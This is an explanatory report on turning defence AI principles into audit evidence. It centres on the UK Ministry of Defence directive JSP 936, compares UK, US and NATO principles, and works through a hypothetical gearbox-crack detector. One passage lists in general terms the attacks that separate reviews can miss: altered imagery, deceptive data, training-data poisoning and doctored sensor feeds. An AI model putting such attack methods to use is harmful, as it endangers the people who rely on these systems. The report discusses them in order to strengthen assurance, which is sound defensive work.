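# How AI principles become audit evidence in defence and national security

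## What assurance and audit mean for military and intelligence AI

AI assurance means gathering, judging and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements in a stated use. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI to recognise objects in surveillance imagery, plan logistics and advise commanders. The British and American defence ministries and NATO each published a short list of principles for such systems between 2020 and 2022, and all three include reliability.

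The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". Nobody can audit this requirement as it stands, because it doesn't specify a task, operating conditions, a measure of success, a threshold or who decides whether a system has passed. The AI Knowledge Tree, a set of discussion cards for British defence project teams, includes the question this leaves open: "how do we decide if an AI system is 'suitably' reliable?"

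Civilian organisations have the same problem. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) builds on an earlier review of 52 guidance documents that together contained more than 7,700 recommendations. The documents set out many high-level objectives but gave little detail on how to meet them.

### From a principle to something checkable

In a hypothetical example, software reads vibration data from helicopter gearboxes and warns mechanics of cracked gears. Going from an AI principle to having this software in service takes seven steps.

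1. Principle: AI must be reliable.
2. Requirement: on one type of helicopter, with its present sensors, the software must flag at least 95 per cent of gearboxes that have a cracked gear, and no more than 5 per cent of sound ones.
3. Claim: the version awaiting release meets that requirement. (A claim is a statement that evidence can support or refute.)
4. Evidence: testers run the software on recordings that its developers never saw. It flags 39 of 40 cracked gearboxes.
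5. Judgement: a competent person decides whether that result is enough to support the claim.
6. Decision: a named officer approves the software, restricts its use or refuses it.
7. Monitoring: maintenance staff compare the warnings with what workshops find, and call for new tests when the sensors change.

A test score above the threshold may be due to chance. Thirty-nine out of 40 is 97.5 per cent, which clears the threshold, but software with a true detection rate of only 90 per cent for cracked gearboxes would score 39 or better about one time in twelve. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 per cent, testers would need 59 cracked gearboxes and no misses.

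The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936, requires teams to demonstrate an AI system's performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. It makes the risk owner, the named person who accepts and answers for the system's remaining risk, responsible for judging how much confidence is enough. The risk owner may also be under pressure to get the system into service, which is one reason to have an auditor as well.

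### Who checks, and against what

Official definitions of assurance differ on whether it is an activity or a result. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), written mainly for civilian organisations, defines it as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The American definition is more demanding, because an office can hold every scheduled review and still lack grounds for confidence. Those grounds usually take the form of an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

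Several narrower activities feed into assurance, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Activity | Who does the work | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers, trials staff or outsiders | Any measure the tester picks; a test can produce a result without a pass mark |
| Verification | Developers, preferably with a separate team | The system's written requirements |
| Validation | Testers together with users | What the users need |
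| Audit | People with no responsibility for the thing they examine | A standard, policy, contract or law |
| Certification | Usually an outside body, which issues a certificate | A published standard |

JSP 936 sums up verification as the question "did we build it right" and validation as "did we build the right thing". The gearbox software could pass verification but fail validation if it flagged 97 per cent of cracks, but only an hour before the gear broke. It would meet its written requirement but be of little use to a mechanic. The UK Ministry of Defence also tells teams to keep three sets of data apart: one to train the model, one for developers to test it on, and one for a separate team to verify it with.

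An audit adds independence to this process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a definition that the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, calls an audit a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. The auditors must not be responsible for what they examine, but they may work for the same organisation (a first-party audit), its customer (second-party) or an unconnected body (third-party).

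The British principles use "audit" more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for audits of "either the systems or their outputs", deep enough to satisfy the people formally accountable for them. Under that wording, an accountable officer could accept a check of outputs alone by the team that built the system, which would not be an audit under ISO's definition.

Certification depends on a standard that everyone accepts, and many AI standards are still in draft or little used. In the UK government's words, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that some certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but none is issued by a body accredited by the national accreditation service, which checks the organisations that issue certificates. A defence buyer who receives a certificate therefore still has to ask what it covers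 and who backs it.

An auditor also has to choose what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. The paper is about companies that build the most capable models, but the levels also apply to defence.

- A model-level audit examines the behaviour of the trained model. For the gearbox software, the auditor reruns the crack-detection tests.
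- A system-level audit examines the technology and procedures around the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. Here the auditor checks that warnings reach a mechanic, and that the log keeps a record when someone dismisses one.
- A governance-level audit examines who may approve, override or stop the system, and whether those people act on proper evidence.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, works mostly at the governance level. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the Pentagon assigns and oversees responsibility for AI.

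Gomez and colleagues rate model-level evidence as the most direct, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways to trick models. They rate governance evidence as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they suit a chatbot better than a helicopter's crack detector, whose inputs may hardly change for years. Governance evidence is also limited because a detector can miss cracks even if a well-run board approved it.

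### Operating conditions and remaining risk

Any claim of reliability holds only under certain conditions. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including sensor, terrain, weather and task, in which engineers have designed it to work and shown that it does. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD or guarantee that it will make no errors inside it.

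Testers therefore have to cover the whole domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside it. Users have to keep checking that they are still within the domain. If the helicopters move from a temperate airfield to a desert, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the software is unchanged. Existing test results may also not apply when a ministry buys a civilian product. JSP 936 requires staff to identify the "military delta", the gap between the conditions the maker designed for and those the forces will meet, and to test for any drop in performance.

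Kapusta and colleagues follow the American military safety standard in treating risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Whatever the tests show, some residual risk remains after controls are in place and working. Suppose mechanics also inspect every gearbox by hand each month. They will catch many of the cracks that the software misses, so the residual risk is lower than an estimate based only on the software's miss rate. That lower figure depends on the quality of the inspections, and a squadron that skips them carries more risk than it has documented. A system-level audit can find this kind of problem, which a model test would miss.

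Kapusta and colleagues accept that no system is free of risk. They ask whether the known residual risks, and the uncertainty about how well anyone understands them, fall within mission, policy and organisational tolerances.

### Three sets of principles side by side

The U.S. Department of Defense announced five principles for AI ethics in February 2020 in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. NATO set out six in its 2021 AI strategy, and the British Ministry of Defence set out five in 2022.

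| Subject | UK Ministry of Defence | US Department of Defense | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle; the preamble treats existing law as the foundation | No separate principle | Lawfulness: comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law |
| Effects on people | Human-centricity: assess good and bad effects on people across the life cycle | No separate principle | No separate principle |
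| Responsibility | Responsibility: establish human responsibility and the means of human control | Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible | Responsibility and accountability: appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
| Understanding | Understanding: the relevant people understand systems and their outputs | Traceable: staff understand the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Explainability and traceability: understandable, transparent applications, with review and validation |
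| Bias and harm | Bias and harm mitigation: reduce the risk of unintended biases or harms | Equitable: take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Reliability | Reliability: systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Reliable: explicit, well-defined uses; testing of safety, security and effectiveness within them | Reliability: explicit, well-defined use cases; testing of safety, security and robustness within them |
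| Stopping a system | No separate principle; human control falls under responsibility | Governable: detect and avoid unintended consequences; disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Governability: similar abilities, plus appropriate human-machine interaction |

NATO's wording is close to the American wording and shares the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". On reliability, both start from "explicit, well-defined" uses, so an auditor can first check whether the use has been written down and fail the system before testing if it has not. The British headline principle on reliability does not include "explicit, well-defined", although the ministry's explanation beneath it refers to "intended design and deployment criteria".

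"Governable" has no exact British counterpart. Under the American principle, engineers should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, which a tester can check by giving the command and timing the response. The British text calls for "clearly defined means" of human control but doesn't specify them. JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use when it behaves outside acceptable bounds, so a British team may well end up with the same off switch. But that rule covers what people must do, so an auditor would have to look for the requirement in a different place.

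The British list is the widest on harm because its principle covers unintended harm of any kind. The American principle "equitable" would not cover a system that injured people of every group equally, so an American auditor would have to pursue that harm under "reliable" or "governable".

The same wording can still lead to different checks, because every version uses "appropriate" without specifying the level. NATO has set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help make its principles usable, and it restated all six in its revised AI strategy. According to GAO, the five US principles still underlie what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. However, a January 2026 US strategy emphasized speed.

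### What national security changes

Secrecy limits who can audit military AI. Under JSP 936, a UK Ministry of Defence directive, a model built on classified data takes at least the same classification as the data, so an outside expert without clearance cannot examine it. The public cannot see all of the rules either. In the public version of the directive, the ministry replaced references to internal policies with a placeholder, and the AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* entry lists the second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, as unavailable to the general public. The ministry promises as much transparency as national security allows.

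Independent auditing then has to come from cleared staff elsewhere in government, or from official auditors with rights of access. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar trade-off inside companies, where auditors who see more technical material give better assurance but create more ways for it to leak. Tiered access can ease the problem, but the public still has to take the audit result largely on trust.

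A test score from a random sample predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble the sample, and an opponent will try to make them differ. If a detector misses 3 per cent of vehicles, an opponent who finds out which ones can paint its other vehicles to match. Kapusta and colleagues list attacks that alter images, feed deceptive data to a decision aid or poison training data, and describe how separate reviews can miss them. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are sound. The robot can pass both reviews even if a doctored sensor feed could make it swerve, because neither group checks for that. For this reason, NATO has called for security audits that stress-test AI.

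Real operating data are also scarce. Kapusta and colleagues note that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. The need grows quickly, since even one modest claim about the gearbox requires 59 examples of a single fault on one helicopter type. Data from wartime conditions are rarer still. Simulated data can fill some of the gap, but the UK Ministry of Defence cautions that a model may pick up on features of an image that a human would not notice, so a simulation that looks convincing to an officer may still be a poor test.

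Some military systems are meant to do harm, which complicates the audit criteria more than the measurement. A civilian auditor can treat an injury as a failure, but an auditor of a weapon has to separate the intended effect on a lawful target from all other effects, a distinction JSP 936 makes explicitly. The 2022 principles likewise concern harms "beyond those already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks". The auditor thus depends on an earlier legal and ethical judgement about what is acceptable. If that judgement is vague or secret, an outsider can learn very little from a finding that the system caused no unacceptable harm. The ministry also says that the forces should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider negative impact, even when they use a system for its military effect.

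Suppliers hold much of the evidence, including what data trained the model, which tests it failed and what changed between versions. The UK government's roadmap reports that firms may withhold this information from assurers to protect trade secrets or because they fear that sharing it would weaken their security. JSP 936 requires the same confidence in bought AI as in AI the ministry builds itself, and warns that teams may need extra assurance capability to make up for missing evidence.

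A buyer who does not secure rights to data and test results in the original contract has little leverage later. GAO has reported that officials at four US agencies, including the Department of Defense, were not prepared to share lessons from AI purchases, such as useful terms on data rights and testing, because their policies did not require them to collect any.

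## The British defence directive JSP 936

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a rulebook that the UK Ministry of Defence issues to its military and civilian staff. The one on AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the five principles of 2022 into instructions for project teams. In October 2025 the ministry described it as the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It binds the ministry's staff but is not legislation, and it applies to companies only through the contracts that those staff write.

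The ministry published version 1.1 in November 2024, but parts of the armed forces were already following the directive. The agenda in the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) includes a briefing from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency on how they were implementing it. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a later version by early December, though a review need not produce one.

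Part 1 is the directive, and the unpublished Part 2 contains the guidance. In a cover note, officials called Part 1 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### Scope and force

The UK Ministry of Defence describes AI as machines that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially when they learn those tasks from data. Its diagram of techniques ranges from large language models to linear regression, a statistical method that many people wouldn't call AI. The ministry deliberately left the boundary vague because the field changes quickly.

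JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, language models for human resources, and tools that plan logistics. It excludes public search engines and predictive text. It also excludes common office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, provided "the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Whether the directive covers an office assistant therefore depends on the output. It doesn't cover an officer's use of Copilot to tidy up meeting notes, but it probably covers using Copilot to draft an assessment of an enemy position.

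The ministry refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a team builds and uses a system, so if two teams start from the same concept, one may comply while the other does not.

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff have to consider and apply as far as possible. For example, teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and should gather the verification data in a separate exercise. An auditor can fail a project that has no separate verification data. If the team split a single collection into all three sets, the auditor can ask why but can't report a breach of a compulsory rule.

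The ministry accepts that some AI applications cannot comply with every requirement, and the tailoring clause (paragraphs 17 and 18) allows a team to depart even from a "must" if it assesses and manages the extra risk. Suppose the ministry inherits gearbox software whose maker has lost the original training recordings. The team cannot meet paragraph 202's compulsory requirement to document where the data came from. It can instead record the gap, test the software harder on fresh recordings and count what it still doesn't know as part of the system's risk. The ministry names no requirement that teams may never tailor, and no special approver for departures. It controls departures indirectly, because extra risk can raise a project's risk rating, and projects with higher ratings need approval from more senior people.

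### What the principles oblige a project to produce

For human-centricity, a project must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, and assess the impact on each group. The UK Ministry of Defence names "targets of military action" among these groups, alongside its own personnel and civilians. The assessment must cover all of the system's modes and levels of autonomy. The ministry recommends working through the "seven factors" of human security, which range from physical harm to access to food, but it lists eight, so a checklist should include all eight.

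Under the responsibility principle, the team must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use. It must also name who is responsible for the factors that contribute to an outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. A separate analysis must show which functions belong to people and which to the AI, to prevent an "accountability gap" between them. The team must review all of this when the context changes. The context can change while the software stays the same, for example if a squadron that used gearbox warnings only to decide which helicopters to inspect starts using them to decide which ones fly the next day.

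JSP 936's principle of understanding begins with a list of the groups who deal with the system and how well each needs to understand it. A mechanic, for example, needs to know what a warning means and when to distrust it, but not how the network is structured. Every model in real use must come with information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that this information is available.

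For transparency, paragraph 40 also requires a statement on documents and images that AI helped to produce, and the directive's own foreword has one. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance across the ministry. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported after a freedom of information request that the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

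For bias and harm mitigation, teams must analyse their data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and write monitoring and mitigation strategies where harm may arise. They must also consider harm from deliberate bias. For example, engineers may tune a camera at a base to flag too many people as intruders rather than too few, but the team must still consider the harm to people the camera wrongly flags.

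### Reliability from target to acceptance

Reliability has the longest chain of requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence divides the principle into reliability, robustness and security. A reliable system achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, a robust one responds appropriately to inputs outside its design, and a secure one withstands accidents and attacks.

The chain starts with performance targets, which paragraph 76 requires teams to define for the operating context. The targets for the gearbox software were to flag at least 95 per cent of cracked gearboxes and no more than 5 per cent of sound ones. The ministry does not set figures for the targets or for the confidence with which teams must show they are met. It does require teams to limit what a system can do by place, time or function, partly because a narrower system's performance is easier to quantify.

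Paragraphs 170 to 173 cover testing. Testers must cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), so they would run the gearbox software at the highest and lowest temperatures and loads it will meet, as well as at typical ones. They must also show that it behaves safely outside the ODD. If a sensor works loose, for example, it would be safe for the software to report that it has no valid reading, but not that the gearbox is sound. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones, because retraining can erase abilities that a model used to have, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Paragraph 173 uses only "should" when requesting evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the ODD the tests covered.

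Once the system is in service, staff must check that its surroundings are still within its ODD and monitor its performance (paragraphs 179 and 180). The ministry leaves the frequency of both checks to judgement. When faults are rare, checking the surroundings can give much earlier warning than monitoring performance. If a fleet has ten cracked gearboxes a year and the detection rate falls from 95 to 80 per cent, then in more than a third of years the software will still miss at most one crack. A mechanic who reads in the maintenance log that someone has fitted new sensors can ask for new tests without waiting for missed cracks.

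The results go to the risk owner, who must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. Teams must report any known security vulnerabilities that remain and any failure modes they could not design out. The ministry sets no pass mark, so two risk owners could reach different decisions from the same results without either breaking a rule.

### At least as good as what it replaces

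When AI replaces an existing system or a human, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may be able to argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" (GALE) to what it replaces. Paragraph 208 gives the example of software that plans vehicle routes people used to plan, where the risk of failure should be no greater than before.

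This standard is attractive because nobody has to decide from first principles how safe is safe enough. But the ministry never defines "globally", and a total can hide a dangerous change in the mix of errors. For example, mechanics inspecting by hand might find 90 of every 100 cracked gearboxes, made up of 72 of the 80 with cracks in the gear teeth and 18 of the 20 with cracks in a shaft. New software might find 91, made up of 79 of the 80 and 12 of the 20. If a broken shaft brings a helicopter down and a broken tooth only grounds it, the software would make the fleet less safe despite finding more cracks. Paragraph 208 refers to risk, which includes severity, so a careful assessor would reject this software as it stands. Paragraph 77 refers to performance targets, and a team that relied on it alone could accept the software.

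The comparison also needs a measured baseline, because an organisation that has never tested its mechanics on gearboxes known to be cracked can't say how accurate the software has to be to match them. Errors may also cluster differently, since a tired mechanic misses cracks on one shift, while a software flaw recurs on every helicopter that runs it.

### Where the trace breaks

Engineers usually check safety software by tracing each requirement down to the code and back. A system-level requirement might be to warn mechanics before a cracked gear fails. A high-level software requirement states what the software must do, such as flag 95 per cent of cracked gearboxes from their vibration. Low-level requirements specify how it does this, for example by raising a warning whenever vibration at the frequency where the gear teeth mesh exceeds a set level. A programmer writes that rule, and a reviewer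 can find it in the code, test it and identify the requirement it serves.

A machine-learning model may contain no explicit rule that a reviewer can trace to a requirement. Its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no reviewer can match an individual number to a requirement. In paragraph 139 of JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that the trace between requirements and software is often lost, in both directions, at the low-level stage, which makes it hard to ensure that the software meets its requirements. For higher-risk systems, the ministry wants teams to record why they chose AI over other approaches and to get those reasons agreed.

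Under paragraph 144, where a model learns a behaviour, the team must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Data requirements thus largely replace low-level requirements. The gearbox team, for example, would specify recordings from each sensor at each engine load, with enough examples of each kind of crack, instead of writing a rule about vibration levels.

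The ministry takes four properties of good data from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021). Data should be relevant to the intended behaviour in the ODD, complete across the range of possible inputs, accurate in reflecting the real application, and balanced for training the model. Balance and completeness can conflict. Cracked gearboxes are rare, so a training set that mirrors the fleet may contain too few for the model to learn from, and the ministry allows teams to over-represent them. Testers then have to correct for the surplus when they estimate how many warnings a squadron will see each week.

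Data requirements are easier to inspect than a trained model, but they don't show what the model has learned. If most of the recordings of cracked gearboxes came from one workshop whose recorder hummed, the model might learn to detect the hum. If the team then split those recordings at random into training, test and verification data, all three sets would contain the hum and the model would pass every test. Recordings from a second workshop would expose the error. The ministry recommends such separate collection "where possible" but doesn't require it, although the strength of the whole substitute can depend on it.

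### Testing in place of explanation

The same opacity makes the principle of understanding hard to apply. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in paragraph 60 that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It argues that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Tests can establish the overall level of risk, and people can weigh that risk against the benefit, even if nobody can explain any single output.

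This argument is a good one when the decision is whether to buy or field a system. A buyer choosing between two gearbox monitors needs to know how many cracks each one misses, and a fluent explanation from the worse monitor would be of little use. The argument also suits AI whose output varies between runs. In *Armed Forces*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about such systems, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) expected training simulations and planning exercises to need "robust assurance so that outcomes remain valid and repeatable". A language model may word its plan differently each time, but testers can still measure how often the plans are sound.

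However, the estimate of overall risk is reliable only to the extent that the tests match real use. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an AI system might perform well in development and then encounter entirely new data patterns in a real conflict. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), exhaustive testing is infeasible because the behaviour of these systems varies with inputs and conditions. An explanation can help because it may reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason. An engineer who learned that the gearbox model relied on a hum would reject it regardless of its score.

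Overall performance is also a poor guide for someone who has to act on one output. If ten gearboxes in a fleet of 1,000 are cracked, software that exactly meets its two targets will, on average, flag nine or ten of them along with about 50 sound ones, so only about one warning in six is right. A mechanic can check a warning by opening the gearbox, but an operator whose screen labels a distant vehicle as hostile may have no equivalent check. *White paper* (2026), on applying civilian research to defence, argues that without a justification trail, a human operator has nothing to check before acting on a classification. It proposes combining classifications from several sensors with explicit rules on when force is allowed.

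*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decision-making, treats behavioural benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, partly because they cannot settle who is morally responsible or what military action is lawful.

Elsewhere in the directive, the ministry recommends but does not require some help for operators. Models should be interpretable and give measures of uncertainty, teams should identify other sources of information for operators who take advice from AI, and an expert should check outputs that support risky decisions. Because these measures are optional, paragraph 60 is convincing for systems whose individual errors somebody can catch or tolerate, but much less convincing where a single error can kill and the operator has no second source of information.

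Performance can substitute for explanation only if someone produces the performance figures. In April 2026 an MP asked how the ministry would ensure the reliability of AI in drones that look for explosives. Pollard (2026), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, cited human control over decisions, the separation of AI functions from flight control and munitions, and user trials. He gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The equipment was still on trial, with no formal programme to buy it at scale, so final figures may not have existed. Still, his answer described only safeguards, so a reader could not have used it to make the judgement that paragraph 60 describes.

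### When the evidence cannot be good enough

The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for risk in the assurance process itself, as distinct from the risk that the system fails. Causes of assurance risk include imprecise requirements, broken traceability, excessive complexity and behaviour that adapts over time. For example, a gearbox model that kept learning in service might be excellent, but the team would have tested an earlier version last month and would not know how good the current one was.

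In paragraph 206 the ministry accepts that these problems will make some applications too risky, and says that in those cases "AI must not be adopted". This prohibition has no threshold and no named decision-maker. The ministry seems to expect to use it rarely, since it says in its cover note that a concept nobody could ever deliver responsibly is possible but unlikely. Where a wider system can tolerate some wrong outputs, teams may proceed with a level of assurance proportionate to the harm those outputs could do. An auditor can at least ask whether anyone judged the quality of the evidence separately from the danger of the system, and recorded that judgement.

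Assurance risk can be high for AI that the ministry buys, because the supplier holds much of the evidence. Teams must require suppliers to demonstrate competence, which for safety-related uses means having the right people, processes and experience as well as evidence about the product. A supplier that builds on open-source code or someone else's model must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. Teams must also assure and document the origin of all training and test data. However, the directive only recommends that they consider access to data and algorithms, and settle who owns them, when they write the contract. A team that doesn't do this may later be unable to assure and document the data's origin.

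### Ratings, approvals and annual statements

JSP 936 requires every use of AI to receive an ethical risk rating, which combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood. The UK Ministry of Defence sets a level of approval for each of the five ratings.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Severe | Second Permanent Under-Secretary, or ministers by exception |
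| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |
| Minor | The Top Level Budget organisation, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |

The Second Permanent Under-Secretary is one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Top Level Budget organisations are its main divisions, such as the Army. A project with high enough ethical risk can go to ministers even when its cost alone would not require it.

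The level of approval depends on the residual risk rating, which assumes that controls are "working as intended". This gives teams a reason to design good controls, but an optimistic view of those controls can also lower the level of approval required. If the gearbox software would rate as major without monthly inspections but moderate with them, the decision stays inside the Army. If squadrons then skip the inspections, the system runs at a risk that only a more senior body has the authority to accept. The ministry requires a new assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest a different overall risk, but someone has to notice and report that practice has changed.

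JSP 936 calls for special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects" and in novel or contentious ways, but the use of physical force does not automatically determine a project's rating. If the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department, staff must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets AI ethics policy.

Each Top Level Budget organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that all AI projects within their responsibility have appropriate assurance. When a system moves from development into operational use, the outgoing RAISO must check that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide for companies, points out that suppliers don't have to appoint an equivalent.

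The RAISO relies on project teams to report their own risks. Under paragraph 104, the senior official responsible for a project must inform the RAISO if the project's AI is "medium or high risk". Those words don't appear on the five-step scale, and the UK Ministry of Defence doesn't explain how the two scales correspond. "Medium" might mean moderate or major, so a team with a moderate rating could reasonably be unsure whether it has to report.

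Each year, the executive board of every Top Level Budget organisation must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance about its own organisation, supported by "appropriate, auditable evidence". The ministry recommends an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, but Part 1 does not require anyone outside the organisation to examine the annual statement or the evidence for it. "Auditable" means only that an auditor could check the evidence, so a board can meet the requirement in a year when no auditor does.

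## Putting JSP 936 into practice

In May 2024, six months before JSP 936 became public, the Army was already preparing for its annual statement. Officials from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and maintains the Royal Navy's submarines, described their progress to the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, which includes outside academics and engineers. The ministry published the minutes as *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024). The Army was setting up an AI centre, partly to identify all the AI it had. The submarine agency planned to fit AI into its existing safety procedures and risk tolerances.

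Participants at the meeting warned against letting ethical risk assessment become a tick-box exercise. Teams have to find acceptable trade-offs, and these change with the operation, so teams cannot settle them in advance with a checklist.

The panel also discussed urgent capability requirements, the ministry's route for buying equipment quickly when an operation needs it. Participants suggested that a more explainable system might make up for a lack of rigorous testing when time is short. This reverses the reasoning in paragraph 60 of the directive, where good test results make up for a missing explanation. A neural network bought in a hurry could lack both rigorous testing and an explanation. Participants also called it "questionable" to trade robustness and reliability for speed.

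The pressure for speed has since grown. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a purchasing model that started in April 2026 and gives software and AI a three-month fast track, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. In June, the Defence Secretary and other leaders used the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) to urge staff to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. But some evidence takes longer than three months to collect. A fleet with ten cracked gearboxes a year would need about six years to supply the 59 that the gearbox testers want, unless someone has kept old recordings.

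### What the senior officers reported

By October 2025, 17 organisations had each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). These organisations include the three armed services, the defence research laboratory, the UK Ministry of Defence's police force and AWE, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements the RAISOs submitted in the directive's first year.

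RAISOs oversee assurance but don't assure any system themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and says that RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI. The Army's RAISO would therefore check that someone competent had judged the gearbox trial and that bad results could be escalated. The project's own specialists and its risk owner would still decide whether 39 cracks out of 40 is good enough.

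Those specialists are scarce. Every statement identified the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff as a problem, and the ministry ranks it as the most significant challenge. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. Some had adapted the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work. The ministry thought well of early experiments with working-level Responsible AI Officers. These officers work in individual units, report incidents and pass concerns up to the RAISO, much as safety officers do.

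The organisations also reported trouble with suppliers, whose ability varied. They wanted more consistent contract terms and more experts to check what they were buying. The ministry expects duplicated work without these, particularly where an organisation knows too little about AI to demand enough of its suppliers.

The ministry calls its implementation "formative", but its overall verdict is that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". Readers can't check this because the ministry gives no figures for either. It doesn't name any AI systems, say how many projects fall under each ethical risk rating, or report any test results, incidents or refusals. It ends by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but lists none.

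These omissions are partly because the ministry set out to examine the maturity of its organisations. In audit terms, the exercise covered only the governance level, and each organisation described itself. The ministry doesn't say whether anyone independent has checked the evidence behind the statements.

Secrecy partly explains why the ministry publishes so little, though a count of projects by risk rating would be of little use to an enemy. The ministry also holds much more detail than it publishes. According to the AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*, it keeps an internal library of AI projects that records the ethical concerns each one raised and how the team dealt with them. In December 2025 the ethics panel suggested using case studies to show how the principles had worked in practice, including the trade-offs and who made the decisions. The proposals it had seen put too little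 emphasis on trust, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

### A handbook for project teams

The senior officers' statements showed that the work of turning policy into guidance for particular uses was unfinished. The main attempt so far is the AI Practitioner's Handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's unit for spreading AI across the forces. According to Whittaker, it follows a system from design to use and supplies templates, checklists and a map of who should produce which evidence and when to escalate a problem. It divides the people involved into business, technical and user groups and stresses that all three should have a say, so that testing covers the operation as well as the software.

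Two of its documents do different jobs. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, which the team updates as the model changes. A system card covers the wider system and the setting in which people use it. For the gearbox software, the model card would give the detection rate and say which recordings the testers used. The system card would include the sensors, the screen that shows the warnings and the monthly inspections by hand. If a squadron stopped inspecting, the model card would still be accurate but the system card would be wrong. (Researchers had proposed a system card for AI bought by British security agencies in 2024.)

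According to Whittaker, the handbook treats assurance as a cycle, with teams returning to the risks and benefits throughout a system's life. Its templates should make projects easier to compare and missing documents easier to spot. But a risk owner can't tell from a completed "performance" box how much performance is enough. The section on law, ethics and governance, where the ethics panel had most feared a checklist, was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

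### Ranking models in the Arena

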